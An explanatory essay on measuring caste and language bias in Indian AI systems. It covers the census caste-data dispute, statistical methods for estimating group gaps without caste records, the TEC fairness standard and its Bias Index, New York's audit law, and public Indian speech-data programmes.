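The last census to count every caste took place in 1931, under British rule. In 2011 the government ran a separate Socio-Economic and Caste Census but never officially released the caste results. Prokerala's *SECC 2011 caste data unreliable, several entries had numbers, symbols* (2026) summarises the government's explanation, given in a 2021 affidavit to the Supreme Court. Fieldworkers had no standard list of castes, and their entries contained more than 4.6 million different names. Maharashtra had 428,677, compared with 494 entries on its official lists of Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and OBCs. More than 99% of the names in that state had fewer than 100 people each. In Kerala, fieldworkers spelt the name of one community, the Mappilas, in 40 ways, and each spelling became a separate caste.

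India's current census is the first since 1931 to ask everyone's caste. According to The Pioneer's *Census 2027 to collect caste details for first time* (2026), the count was due in September 2026 in Ladakh and other snow-bound areas, and will begin in 2027 everywhere else. An auditor could use the results to find what share of a district's population belongs to each caste, but not to identify the castes of a lender's individual customers.

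### The dispute over the open-ended question

The Indian government published the questions for the 2027 census on 14 August 2026. People who belong to neither a Scheduled Caste nor a Scheduled Tribe state their caste in their own words, and the census worker writes it down (Sharma, 2026, *The OBC conundrum in India’s Census 2027*). Critics objected that this repeats the method used in 2011. The government had said in its 2021 affidavit that a drop-down menu "would have been ideal".

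The dispute grew in September. J K Bajaj, a member of a government commission on dividing the OBCs into subgroups, predicted in an interview with Nair (2026), *Open-ended caste census could be chaotic; AI cannot fix errors*, that the data would be unusable. Workers might record one caste under two spellings, "Balija" and "Balaja", while "Bhandari" can mean different communities in different regions. Bajaj said AI could not repair such errors and that officials had no legal power to merge entries afterwards. On 9 September Jairam Ramesh of the opposition Congress party repeated the party's demand for a certified list of castes, according to Webindia123's *Caste census about ensuring social justice* (2026).

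Bajaj is probably too pessimistic about spelling. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* presents a program that matches different versions of a name, even across scripts. In a test similar to the census problem, the program had to match job descriptions written by American census workers in 1940 to an official list of occupations. The "Bhandari" problem is harder because the name alone is not enough to resolve it, although a person's district, language and occupation might help. Merging some names would also have legal consequences. According to the affidavit, "Powar" is a listed OBC caste and "Pawar" is not, so combining them would change how many people count as OBC.

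*Census 2027* (Ranjan, 2026) reports that Pronab Sen, a former chief statistician, would have preferred a single question with the options SC, ST, OBC and others. That would give auditors usable totals sooner, because most bias tests use these categories. But it would not show differences between jatis within a category, which the open-ended answers could reveal if officials can clean them. Some people might also be unsure whether they count as OBC, since the central and state governments keep separate lists.

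The courts have left the format of the census caste question to the government. The Madras High Court dismissed a request to add an OBC category (Sajeev, *Policy Decision*, 2026). On 12 October the Supreme Court asked the government how it would identify false caste claims (Hindustan Times, *SC seeks caste verification SOP under Census*, 2026). On 28 October it declined a petition for a drop-down menu of OBC castes, called the format a policy decision and sent the petition to the census commissioner to consider (The New Indian Express, *SC declines plea for pre-loaded OBC caste menu in Census 2027*, 2026).

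### Four ways to estimate a gap

An auditor who lacks caste records has four main options.

| Method | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a consenting sample | The gap among people who answer | They may differ from people who don't |
| Infer caste from surnames | The gap between people with different labels | Some labels are wrong |
| Compare districts | Whether areas with more Dalits fare worse | Districts differ in many other ways |
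| Send matched fictional applicants | Whether the system reacts to a sign of caste | It misses proxies that the test holds constant |

The most direct method is to ask people which group they belong to. American lenders generally cannot require applicants for car loans or credit cards to state their race, but *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) notes that lenders may invite applicants to do so, for compliance checks only.

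People's willingness to answer a survey about their caste may depend on how the lender treated them. Suppose a lender refuses 30% of Dalit applicants and 15% of General applicants, and those it refused are half as likely to answer. Among the people who answer, the refusal rates will be 17.6% and 8.1%, so a 15-point gap will look like 9.5 points. The lender knows whom it refused, so it can correct this by counting each refused respondent twice. But it cannot correct for Dalits who hide their caste because they don't trust the lender. People might answer more honestly if an independent body ran the survey and kept the answers.

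### Inferring caste from surnames

Auditors can use surnames to estimate every customer's group membership without asking them. American auditors often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines the racial mix of people with a given surname with the racial mix of the neighbourhood. Regulators used it to support a $98 million fine against a car lender, and critics argued that it exaggerated the gap between racial groups. BISG depends on official tables of surnames by race, and India has no equivalent for caste.

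Researchers have trained models to infer group membership. Vahini, Bantupalli and colleagues (2022), in *Decoding Demographic un-fairness from Indian Names*, used records from an engineering entrance exam that listed each candidate's category. Their best model used name and state to distinguish General candidates from those in the reserved categories (SC, ST and OBC), with about 75% accuracy. They then used a similar model to label 4 million users of Koo, an Indian social network, and multiplied each user's number of followers by their number of posts. The total for General users was 10.47 times that for reserved-category users. A few accounts with huge followings can dominate such a total, so mislabelling even one of them could change the ratio considerably.

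Large language models can now infer caste without special training. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash classify members of parliament in reserved seats as Scheduled Caste (SC) or Scheduled Tribe (ST). It was right for 129 of 130, but it may have recognised some of these politicians. Less prominent people are a better test, and the model correctly labelled 73 of 75 SC landholders in Bihar but only 36 of 75 SC village heads in Rajasthan.

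### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Suppose a system refuses a share a of group A and a share b of group B. Let pA be the share of people labelled A who truly belong to A, and pB the share of people labelled B who truly belong to A. The refusal rates that the auditor observes are then:

labelled A: pA × a + (1 − pA) × b

labelled B: pB × a + (1 − pB) × b

Subtracting the second from the first gives:

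observed gap = (a − b) × (pA − pB)

If 80% of the people labelled A and 30% of those labelled B truly belong to A, a true gap of 10 points between A and B will be measured as 10 × (0.8 − 0.3), or five points. An auditor who knows both shares can divide the measured gap by 0.5 to recover the true one.

These shares depend on how common the group is and how accurate the software is. Suppose 16.6% of a lender's customers are SC and the software wrongly labels 10% of the others as SC. If it finds SC customers as often as Gemini did in Bihar, 66% of the people it labels SC will be SC, as will 0.6% of the people it doesn't. With the Rajasthan rate, the figures are 49% and 10%. A 10-point gap between SC customers and the others would appear as 6.5 points in the first case and 3.9 in the second, so an auditor who didn't correct the figures might conclude that the lender was fairer in Rajasthan.

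The formula assumes that, within each true group, the system treats mislabelled people the same as correctly labelled people. This may well be false. For example, Dalits with a caste-neutral surname such as Kumar are more likely than other Dalits to be mislabelled as General, and less likely to be rejected by a recruiter who discriminates by surname.

In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) linked the records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had stated their own race, to typical car insurance prices for each voter's postcode, age and gender. Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters. When the researchers instead inferred race from names and postcodes, the observed gap was $3.42. About 74% of the people labelled Black were Black, as were 11% of those labelled white, so the formula predicts a gap of about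 $1.68. The researchers' own calculation, which includes other racial groups, gives $1.71.

The labels exaggerated the gap because their errors depended on where people lived. White people in mostly Black areas were more likely to be labelled Black, and they also paid those areas' higher premiums. Even after adjustment for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment, the inferred gap was about 30% too large. This dataset is an unusually hard case because postcode helps determine both the label and the price. In other cases inference understates the gap. *STRATA* (2025) cites research on small-business lending in which labelling errors biased the measured approval gap by up to 43%, and Xin and colleagues cite the same research as a case of understatement.

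A lender that wants to use surname inference in India should therefore first ask a few thousand customers for their caste. It could then measure pA and pB, and check whether it refuses mislabelled Dalits as often as correctly labelled ones.

### Comparing districts

District averages require no information about individuals, but the difference between districts is much smaller than the gap between groups. If 30% of people are SC in one district and 10% in another, a 10-point gap in refusal rates between SC applicants and others produces a difference of only two points between the districts. If poor harvests also raise refusals by four points for everyone in the first district, the difference becomes six points. An auditor who divides that by 0.2, the difference in SC share, will report a 30-point gap. The method works better for Scheduled Tribes, because some areas are overwhelmingly tribal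 and others have almost no tribal residents.

Labelling everyone by their area's majority can be even more misleading. Chen, Kallus and colleagues describe a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The rich area contains 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor area the reverse. The lender therefore approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who labels everyone in the rich area as group A and everyone in the poor area as group B would measure a gap of 100 points.

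The researchers suggest counting each resident of the rich area as 70% A and 30% B instead. This gives the correct gap of 40 points, but only because the lender treats neighbours alike. In their second example, the lender favours group B within each neighbourhood, and the true gap is 10 points. Majority labels give a gap of 46 points, and fractional labels give 18.4.

### Matched fictional applicants

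In a matched test, the auditor submits the same application twice and changes only a sign of caste, such as the surname. The Indian hiring experiment of 2007 used this method with employers, and the résumé tests described earlier used it with language models. The auditor chooses the caste, so nobody has to disclose their own caste or guess someone else's. Income and schooling are the same in both applications, so a consistent difference in the results must come from the changed sign of caste.

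This makes the test good at detecting a direct reaction to caste, but it misses any proxy that stays the same in both versions, such as the postcode. Auditors can vary postcodes and schools too, but they then have to decide which combinations are realistic.

Recruiters also have to recognise the sign of caste. If only half of them recognise a surname as Dalit, the test will show about half the discrimination that occurs when the surname is recognised. Auditors should therefore check names and other cues with people from the region first. Outsiders will struggle to test real lenders this way, because a fictional borrower has no Aadhaar number or credit file. The lender, or an auditor with access, can run the test on a copy of the model.

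### How many people an audit needs

Even perfect caste records are of little use if the sample is too small. Suppose an auditor wants to detect that a system errs for 10% of one group and 15% of another. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real gap, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists (80% power). With 0.10 and 0.15:

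n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 680

An audit that compares two groups needs about 680 people in each, or 1,360 in total, which is manageable. But dividing people by four caste categories, 22 scheduled languages, five income bands and two genders gives 4 × 22 × 5 × 2 = 880 combinations. At 680 people per combination, the audit needs about 600,000 people, roughly 16 times the 36,691 speakers that *Voice of India* recorded.

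Even 600,000 is optimistic, because if the auditor compares each cell with a reference group, about 44 of the 880 comparisons will raise a false alarm when the system is perfectly fair. Limiting the chance of any false alarm to 5% requires about 2,060 people per cell, or 1.8 million in total. Some cells do not contain enough people in the whole country. Sanskrit, for example, has about 25,000 native speakers, an average of 625 in each of its 40 cells.

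The required sample size also depends on the method. If surname labels halve the measured gap, the auditor needs about 2,800 people per group instead of 680. Matched applications require far fewer. Suppose a model refuses only the Dalit version of 6% of applications and only the General version of 1%. The gap is again five points, but about 220 pairs are enough to detect it because differences between applicants no longer add noise. A computer can also easily generate applications for all 880 cells, which is impossible with recordings of real speakers.

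### Pooling small groups

The simplest way to reduce the sample size is to examine one characteristic at a time. About 15,000 people, divided equally among the 22 languages, would provide about 680 per language. The same people could also be compared by caste, income and gender, as long as the sample includes enough from each group.

But this can miss a group that fares badly only because of a combination of traits, like the Dalit women in the previous section's loan example. A statistical model that adds separate effects for caste and gender would predict a 60% approval rate for them, twice the true rate.

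Partial pooling is a compromise that keeps every cell but moves its estimate towards the average:

estimate = w × cell's own rate + (1 − w) × overall rate

The weight w grows with the size of the cell and with how much true rates vary between cells. Suppose the overall error rate is 10% and the true rates typically differ from it by about three percentage points. If a cell of 50 people has a 20% error rate, w is about one-third and the estimate is 13.3%. If a cell of 680 people has the same error rate, w is 0.87 and the estimate is 18.7%.

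Pooling prevents many false alarms, since a rate of 20% among 50 people could easily be chance. But if the true rate really is 20%, pooling hides most of the problem until the auditor has data on more people. Auditors can use pooled estimates to decide where to look, then collect a full sample from the few cells that seem worst. They should also sample groups that local organisations are worried about, even if the pooled estimates for those groups look normal.

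### Translated tests and automated graders

A person's language is easier to observe than their caste, but a gap in a model's scores between languages can come from the test itself. Suppose a model would correctly answer 90% of a set of four-option questions in both Hindi and Odia if they were translated well. If poor translation makes 1% of the Hindi questions and 8% of the Odia ones unanswerable, and the model picks an option at random for those, it will score 89.4% in Hindi and 84.8% in Odia.

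Translated tests can also hide gaps in a model's local knowledge. *Global MMLU* (2025), which introduced the test that Anthropic uses to compare languages, found that 28% of the original questions required culturally specific knowledge, and that 84.9% of the questions requiring geographical knowledge were about North America or Europe. A model could therefore score almost as well in Hindi as in English without knowing much about India. Questions written separately in each language, like those in IndQA, avoid this problem but don't allow a fair comparison between languages. A good audit therefore needs both shared questions, with translations checked by native speakers, and local questions that test local knowledge.

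Many tests also use a language model to mark the answers. If it marks a share f of correct answers as wrong, and a share m of wrong answers as correct, then:

measured error = true error × (1 − m) + (1 − true error) × f

Suppose the model being tested gives wrong answers 10% of the time in both Hindi and Santali, and the grader accepts 5% of wrong answers in both. If the grader rejects 2% of correct answers in Hindi and 12% in Santali, the measured error rates will be 11.3% and 20.3%, a nine-point gap caused entirely by the grader.

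In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Fu and Liu tested five models as graders in 25 languages. The graders' agreement across languages averaged about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and consistency was especially poor in low-resource languages. A grader can also favour related models, as may have happened with the Gemini models in *Voice of India*.

Even if a grader matches human markers on 92% of answers overall, the other 8% could be concentrated in one language. Native speakers should therefore mark a few hundred answers in each language without seeing the grader's marks. The auditor can then estimate f and m for each language and correct the scores.

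### Auditing without a register of castes

Auditors can measure a gap without creating a permanent list of who belongs to which caste. One option is to estimate group totals without relying on any individual's label, as *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) proposes. In a simple version, a small consenting sample shows that surname software labels 80% of SC people as SC, along with 10% of everyone else. The auditor then corrects the totals:

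true SC share = (labelled share − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10)

Suppose the software labels 240 of 1,000 refused applicants and 340 of 2,000 approved ones as SC. After correction for the software's errors, both counts are 200. The lender refused 50% of SC applicants and 31% of others, a gap of 19 points, whereas the raw labels give a gap of 10 points. The lender can delete the labels once it has the totals. The method assumes that the software is equally accurate for refused and approved applicants, and the lender can use the consenting sample to help check this.

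Another option is to protect people's privacy as they answer. Each person privately rolls a die, says "yes, I am SC" on a one, says "no" on a six, and tells the truth on any other number. If one person in six is SC, only half of those who say "yes" will be SC, so the answer reveals little about anyone. By the earlier formula, a 10-point gap will show up as 4.6 points. The auditor can correct this safely because the die roll, unlike a surname, has no connection with how the lender treated someone. This method needs a sample about three times as large, and people have to trust the procedure enough to follow it.

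The lender and an independent auditor can also hold separate files. The lender sends the auditor a code and a decision for each applicant, and the auditor matches these with caste answers it collected itself. The auditor returns only the refusal rate for each group, so loan officers never see anyone's caste. The caste answers could still leak from the auditor's file.

Published results can expose people too. If a village has only one tribal applicant and the lender reports a 100% refusal rate for tribal applicants there, everyone can tell that person was refused. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise to each count, so that the published figure hardly depends on any one person. At a fairly strict setting, the noise typically changes a count by about three people. That shifts the error rate by less than half a percentage point in a group of 680, but by about 28 percentage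 points in a group of ten. The smallest groups are therefore the hardest to audit privately, as well as the hardest to sample.

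## Audits and fairness standards

An auditor can estimate a gap between castes without building a register of castes, but someone still has to commission the work, give the auditor access and act on the result. The four common kinds of check differ in all three respects.

| Check | Who does it | When | Access | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The developer, or the company using the system | At any time | Full | Internal changes, if any |
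| Impact assessment | Usually the same company, sometimes with outside help | Before launch, with later updates | Full, including plans | New safeguards, a redesign or a decision not to launch |
| Independent audit | An outsider | Once the system exists, then periodically | Whatever the company or the law allows | A report, which may be public |
| Certificate | A designated body | Before sale or use, with renewals | Enough to run a fixed test | A pass or fail that buyers and regulators can rely on |

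An impact assessment covers more than test results. For the sanitation workers' trackers described earlier, it would include whether to buy them at all.

Audits vary in how independent they are of the company being audited. HackerRank, which sells coding tests to employers, published a summary of an outside audit of its plagiarism detector. The auditor interviewed employees, read documents, watched some of the company's analysis and inspected samples of its bias-testing data. An audit like this can show whether the company reported its own tests honestly, but it is less likely to reveal a problem that the company never tested for.

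### India's telecom standard

In 2023, the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), a technical body in India's Department of Telecommunications, published TEC 57050:2023, a voluntary standard for assessing AI fairness. Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025), two of whom worked at TEC, describe its three steps in *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*. Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal (2026) present an open-source tool that automates the steps in *Nishpaksh*.

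The process starts with a questionnaire about where bias could enter, which places the system at high, medium or low risk. The risk level helps determine how much test data the system needs and how varied it should be. Nishpaksh covers seven areas, including the training data, the model, the user interface and human oversight, and rates each from 1 (very low risk) to 5 (very high). The questions about data, for example, cover whether the data carries over past discrimination and whether people labelled every group's records consistently. The answers depend on what the respondent knows, so a team that has never compared results across castes could truthfully report no known problem.

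The assessor then chooses fairness metrics that suit the system's use and sets a limit for each. Several of these metrics conflict when base rates differ between groups, so a developer who chose them after seeing the results could keep only the ones the system passed. Setting the metrics and limits in advance prevents this.

In the last step, the assessor tests the system and compares the results for each group with the limits. Nishpaksh recalculates each metric on many random resamples of the test data to show how much it could vary by chance. It then compiles a report that the developer can use for self-certification or give to an outside auditor.

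*Fairness Score and Process Standardization* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal, 2022) had earlier proposed a similar procedure for issuing certificates. The certifier tests both the training data and the model's outputs. If the developer withholds the training data, the certificate must state that nobody checked it. The certifier also repeats the test periodically, because a system that keeps learning can become biased later.

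### What industry wanted changed

TEC consulted companies on a draft. BSA (2023), which represents software companies including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Workday, wanted self-assessments instead of outside audits. It argued that AI auditors had no professional body to train or discipline them, that the quality of audits would probably depend on their price, and that auditors might misuse sensitive data. These are real weaknesses, but self-assessment solves only the last one and adds a conflict of interest.

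BSA also wanted the standard to cover only high-risk systems, and gave speech-to-text tools as an example of low-risk ones. The risk of these tools depends on how they are used, as the errors in transcripts of psychiatric interviews showed.

India's technology industry association, nasscom (2023), was more favourable. It suggested trying the draft on government systems such as Digi Yatra, which uses facial recognition at airports, and considering product labels based on the fairness score. It also wanted TEC to remove any notes that might prejudice an auditor from the risk checklist.

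### The Bias Index and Fairness Score

The standard combines its metrics into two numbers that Agarwal and colleagues introduced in their 2022 paper. The Bias Index measures bias on one protected attribute, such as gender:

Bias Index = √[sum of (metric − ideal value)² ÷ number of metrics]

The ideal value is 0 for a metric that subtracts one group's rate from another's and 1 for a metric that divides them. The Fairness Score combines the indices for all the attributes:

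Fairness Score = 1 − √[sum of (Bias Index)² ÷ number of attributes]

A perfectly equal system has a Bias Index of 0 and a Fairness Score of 1. The 2022 paper treats an index of up to 0.1, or a score of at least 0.9, as fair. It compares this tolerance with the American "four-fifths rule", under which a group's selection rate suggests discrimination if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate.

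The paper's results show how much a single number can leave out. The researchers trained a model on a public dataset of German borrowers, then retrained it after balancing the data so that equal shares of men and women were good credit risks.

| Gap between men and women | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in training data (ideal 0) | −0.085 | 0.000 |
| Ratio in training data (ideal 1) | 0.882 | 1.000 |
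| Good risks the model accepts | 0.068 | −0.089 |
| Bad risks the model accepts | 0.133 | 0.167 |
| Average of the two gaps above, with the sign reversed | −0.101 | −0.039 |
| Bias Index | 0.104 | 0.086 |

Balancing the data brought the index below 0.1, the limit for counting a system as fair, but both gaps in the model's decisions grew. The index fell because two of its five metrics describe the training data, which the researchers had just balanced, and because the model's two gaps now pointed in opposite directions and partly cancelled out in the average. An index based only on the three metrics for the model's decisions would have risen from 0.104 to 0.112. The researchers tested on 15% of the dataset's 1,000 borrowers, so chance could explain the change in the model, but the index could still fall while the gaps grew in a larger test.

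As a partial safeguard, the certifier also checks whether each metric is within the tolerance. The 0.167 gap would fail that check at a tolerance of 0.1, but a buyer who saw only the final score would not know it had failed.

The index can also overstate a problem. In a test on health insurance customers, four of the five metrics were within 0.035 of their ideal values, but the fifth, a ratio of 0.752, raised the index to 0.112. The paper concludes that this dataset shows no significant gender bias, although the index exceeds the paper's own limit for bias. Ratios raise the index in this way when the favourable outcome is rare. If 3% of one group and 4% of another receive an offer, the difference is 0.01, but the ratio is 0.75, which is 0.25 below its ideal value of 1.

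Averaging across attributes also hides bias. Suppose a lender's system has a Bias Index of 0.19 for caste and 0 for gender, religion and age. Its Fairness Score is 1 − √(0.0361 ÷ 4), or 0.905, which passes. With caste as the only attribute, the score would be 0.81. A developer could therefore raise the score by adding attributes on which the system shows little bias. The method also tests each attribute separately, so it would miss the unfairness to Dalit women in the earlier loan example.

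### A "fair" model that was less equal

The choice of reference value matters even more. Prakash and colleagues tested Nishpaksh on the American COMPAS data about reoffending, using three models. They trained a baseline with constraints meant to equalise outcomes, and two others without constraints, one with race-related features and one with gender-related features. Their formula for the Bias Index replaces the ideal value with the baseline model's result. The paper does not print the resulting scores, but readers can calculate them from its table of metrics. In this table, 0 means parity for every metric, because the researchers subtracted 1 from the ratio.

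| | "Fair" baseline | Race-biased model | Gender-biased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | 0.187 | 0.106 | −0.287 |
| Ratio of favourable outcomes, minus 1 | 0.753 | 0.368 | −0.699 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.226 | 0.094 | −0.368 |
| Average odds difference | 0.176 | 0.074 | −0.273 |
| Equalised odds | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.273 |
| Bias Index, measured from the baseline | 0 | 0.196 | 0.761 |
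| Bias Index, measured from parity | 0.378 | 0.182 | 0.414 |

The model labelled race-biased is closer to parity than the "fair" baseline on every metric. The difference and ratio between the two groups' rates imply that the baseline gave the favourable prediction to about 44% of the privileged group and 25% of the other, while the race-biased model gave it to 39% and 29%. Yet the race-biased model gets an index of about 0.2, twice the 2022 limit, because the formula counts any distance from the baseline as bias, even in the direction of equality. A perfectly equal model would get a worse index, 0.378, while the baseline automatically gets a perfect 0.

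The reference also changes the overall result. The Fairness Score for race and gender together is 0.44 when measured from the baseline and 0.68 from parity. Both are well below 0.9, but the choice of reference could change how a regulator ranks two products.

The standard's index is almost certainly meant to be measured from parity. Avinash Agarwal, a telecommunications official, co-wrote all three papers, and the earlier two define the index by its distance from ideal values. Measuring from a baseline can help check whether an update has changed a system's behaviour, but the result should not be called a bias score.

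The table raises two further doubts. Prakash and colleagues don't say whether the baseline column compares racial groups or sexes, so comparing it with the race-biased model may not be valid. Either way, the baseline is far from parity. The equalised odds row also contradicts the paper's formula, which adds the two gaps that the average odds difference averages. The row should be at least twice the average odds difference in the row above, but the two are equal. Correcting this raises the race-biased model's index from 0.196 to 0.212, which is still closer to parity than the baseline.

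### Caste, text and speech

Prakash and colleagues present Nishpaksh as a tool for India that accounts for local attributes and proxies. They demonstrated it on American court records, with race and sex as the only protected attributes. The demonstration shows that the software can calculate metrics for two groups, but not that it can find caste bias in an Indian lender's data, which usually has no caste column.

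The tool is also limited to supervised models that learn from tables of data, according to the project's page at IIIT Delhi, where two of its creators work. The standard focuses mainly on the same kind of model. That focus covers a typical credit score but leaves out the chatbots and image generators in which researchers have found caste stereotypes.

In their 2025 paper, Agarwal and colleagues proposed extensions for images, text and large language models. For images, an assessor could record visible characteristics in a table and check whether each group appears often enough. The assessor could also highlight which parts of an image influenced the model, which could reveal that it relied on the background instead of the person. For text, they suggest measuring whether a model's internal representation of a word such as "engineer" is closer to "he" than to "she", or swapping the gender of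 people in test sentences and comparing the results. They propose similar tests for large language models, along with checks on the text these models write.

Most of the text examples concern gender, but an Indian auditor could swap caste-linked surnames in the same way. The three proposed extensions do not include speech recognition, where the gaps between Indian languages are best measured. A word error rate for each language and district would be easier to interpret than a composite score.

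Other Indian bodies are working on related rules. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2025) is a draft that would adopt an international technical report on bias unchanged. In October 2026 the telecom regulator released draft guidelines that would require operators to have AI policies approved by their boards, classify systems by risk, provide human oversight and report serious incidents, according to Business Standard's *Trai proposes AI governance framework, accountability rules for telcos* (2026). Comments were due by 27 November, as IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026) reports. TEC's standard would matter far more if a regulator required companies to use it. BSA had objected to this possibility because the draft standard allowed for regulators in some sectors to demand outside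 certificates.

### How often financial firms check

Checks seem to be uncommon where nobody requires them. In August 2025, a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, published a survey of 612 banks and other financial firms. Of these, 127, or 21%, were using or developing AI. Among those using AI, 35% said they tested for bias and fairness, mostly during development rather than after launch. 14% reported regular audits, and 10% had procedures for reducing bias. About 18% kept audit logs, the records an outsider would need to reconstruct what a system had done.

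The firms reported these answers themselves, and a "bias test" could range from a full comparison of refusal rates by group to a quick look at the data. Since lenders rarely record caste, few of the tests can have covered it directly. The low figures are less alarming for firms that use AI only to sort emails than for those that use it to approve loans.

### New York's compulsory audits

New York City tried making audits compulsory. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the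 two:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 20% of white men and 12% of Black women, the ratio for Black women is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish that figure and keep using the tool. The law's purpose is disclosure, although a low ratio might help a rejected candidate sue under other discrimination laws.

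For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Employers that posted neither did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no report has no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law.

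The city's enforcement did little to resolve this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about such tools, 75% went to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

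Relying on complaints was likely to fail because rejected candidates rarely know that software scored them. The penalties are also small, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. An employer with a poor impact ratio might reasonably fear a lawsuit more than the fine for publishing nothing.

Auditors in New York may also leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. In India, the same rule would let auditors exclude nearly all of the 1,946 listed Scheduled Caste and Scheduled Tribe communities from a national audit. The two broad categories would remain, but Scheduled Tribes make up only 2.8% of the urban population, so their share could be close to the threshold in an audit of urban applicants.

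### Formality or useful record?

Critics of audits can cite most of this evidence. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to keep the scope narrow. A system with a large gap can pass on a composite score, and a biased tool can stay in use under a law with no pass mark. An audit may do harm if officials dismiss complaints because a system is certified, much as officials in Telangana dismissed them because they trusted Samagra Vedika's matches.

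The value of an audit depends on what people outside it can do with the results. Readers can see the problem with the Nishpaksh baseline only because Prakash and colleagues published the metrics for each model. They could not have discovered from a Fairness Score of 0.44 alone that the "fair" model was less equal than the race-biased one. Similarly, the Comptroller's staff could recheck the city's work because Local Law 144 requires certain documents to be public, so staff could see whether any were missing.

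Readers of an audit summary need the number of people in each group to interpret an impact ratio. Suppose a summary reports an impact ratio of 0.8 for women. If the tool selected 10 of 100 men and 4 of 50 women, selecting one more woman would have produced exact parity. If it selected 1,000 of 10,000 men and 400 of 5,000 women, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Readers also need each metric before it is averaged, the reference value, and how the auditor determined group membership. For an Indian lender, the summary should also state the estimated error in any surname-based caste labels, with very small groups protected as described earlier.

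On the present evidence, the critics are right about audits that end in a score or certificate, and New York's experience suggests that requiring publication achieves little without inspections. But these are reasons to change what audits must disclose and who checks them. A regulator could keep a public list of the systems each lender or employer uses, which would show whether a company with no published audit had failed to publish one or had no system to audit. It could also retest a random sample of the listed systems each year. Retesting 5% of 400 systems would mean examining only 20, and no company would know in advance whether its system would be chosen.

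## Public datasets and domestic models as a remedy

An audit can show that a speech system fails Maithili speakers, but fixing it usually takes more recordings of Maithili. Several Indian programmes now pay for such data and for models trained on it. The case for them runs as follows:

1. Foreign companies invest little in languages whose speakers bring in little revenue.
2. Public money can pay for the missing recordings and text.
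3. Models trained on that data will work better for the people whom existing models serve badly.

A separate argument for domestic models is that they reduce a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reports that Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam AI, which sells an alternative, warned against relying on foreign models. Even if he is right, a country could stop relying on foreign suppliers and still serve its own minorities badly.

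### The data programmes

Bhashini, which the Indian government launched in 2022, provides translation, speech recognition and similar services that public websites and apps can use. It has handled over 4 billion requests, according to PIB's *Artificial Intelligence for Culture and Languages* (2026), a government explainer. More than 70 research institutes have helped build its models. The public can get its data and models from Bhashini itself or from AIKosh, the dataset platform of the government's IndiaAI Mission, according to the Ministry of Education's *AI Language Assamese and Other Languages* (2026), a statement to parliament.

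AI4Bharat, the lab in Madras that built Indic Conformer, records speech in the 22 scheduled languages. *IndicVoices* (Javed, Nawale and colleagues, 2024) describes how local coordinators sat with each participant for one to four hours. People answered questions about their lives, gave orders to imaginary shopping apps and acted out phone calls, mostly on their own phones. At least 15% of speakers had to come from each of four age groups and four levels of education.

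Vaani, a project of the Indian Institute of Science and Google, selects speakers by district instead of by language. Coordinators show people photographs, some taken in the same district, and ask them to describe what they see in the language they speak at home (Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues, 2026, *VAANI*). This works for people who can't read and for languages without a script. The project has covered 165 of India's roughly 800 districts.

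| Programme | Run by | Output | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhashini | IT ministry | 246 million pairs of translated sentences, over 350 models | 22 in speech, 36 in text |
| IndicVoices | AI4Bharat | About 23,700 hours from 51,000 speakers | 22 |
| Vaani | Indian Institute of Science, Google | 31,255 hours from 158,441 speakers | 105 |

Transcription is expensive, and Vaani has transcribed only 2,043 of its hours. The rest is still useful. Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *SraVaani 1.0*, built a speech recogniser in three stages:

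1. They hid parts of about 28,000 hours of Vaani recordings and trained the model to pick out each missing part from among 50 wrong ones.
2. They trained it to match 11.8 million clips with the photographs that the speakers were describing.
3. They trained it on about 30,600 hours of transcribed speech in 65 languages, from 24 public sources.

Only the last stage needs transcripts.

### State-backed models

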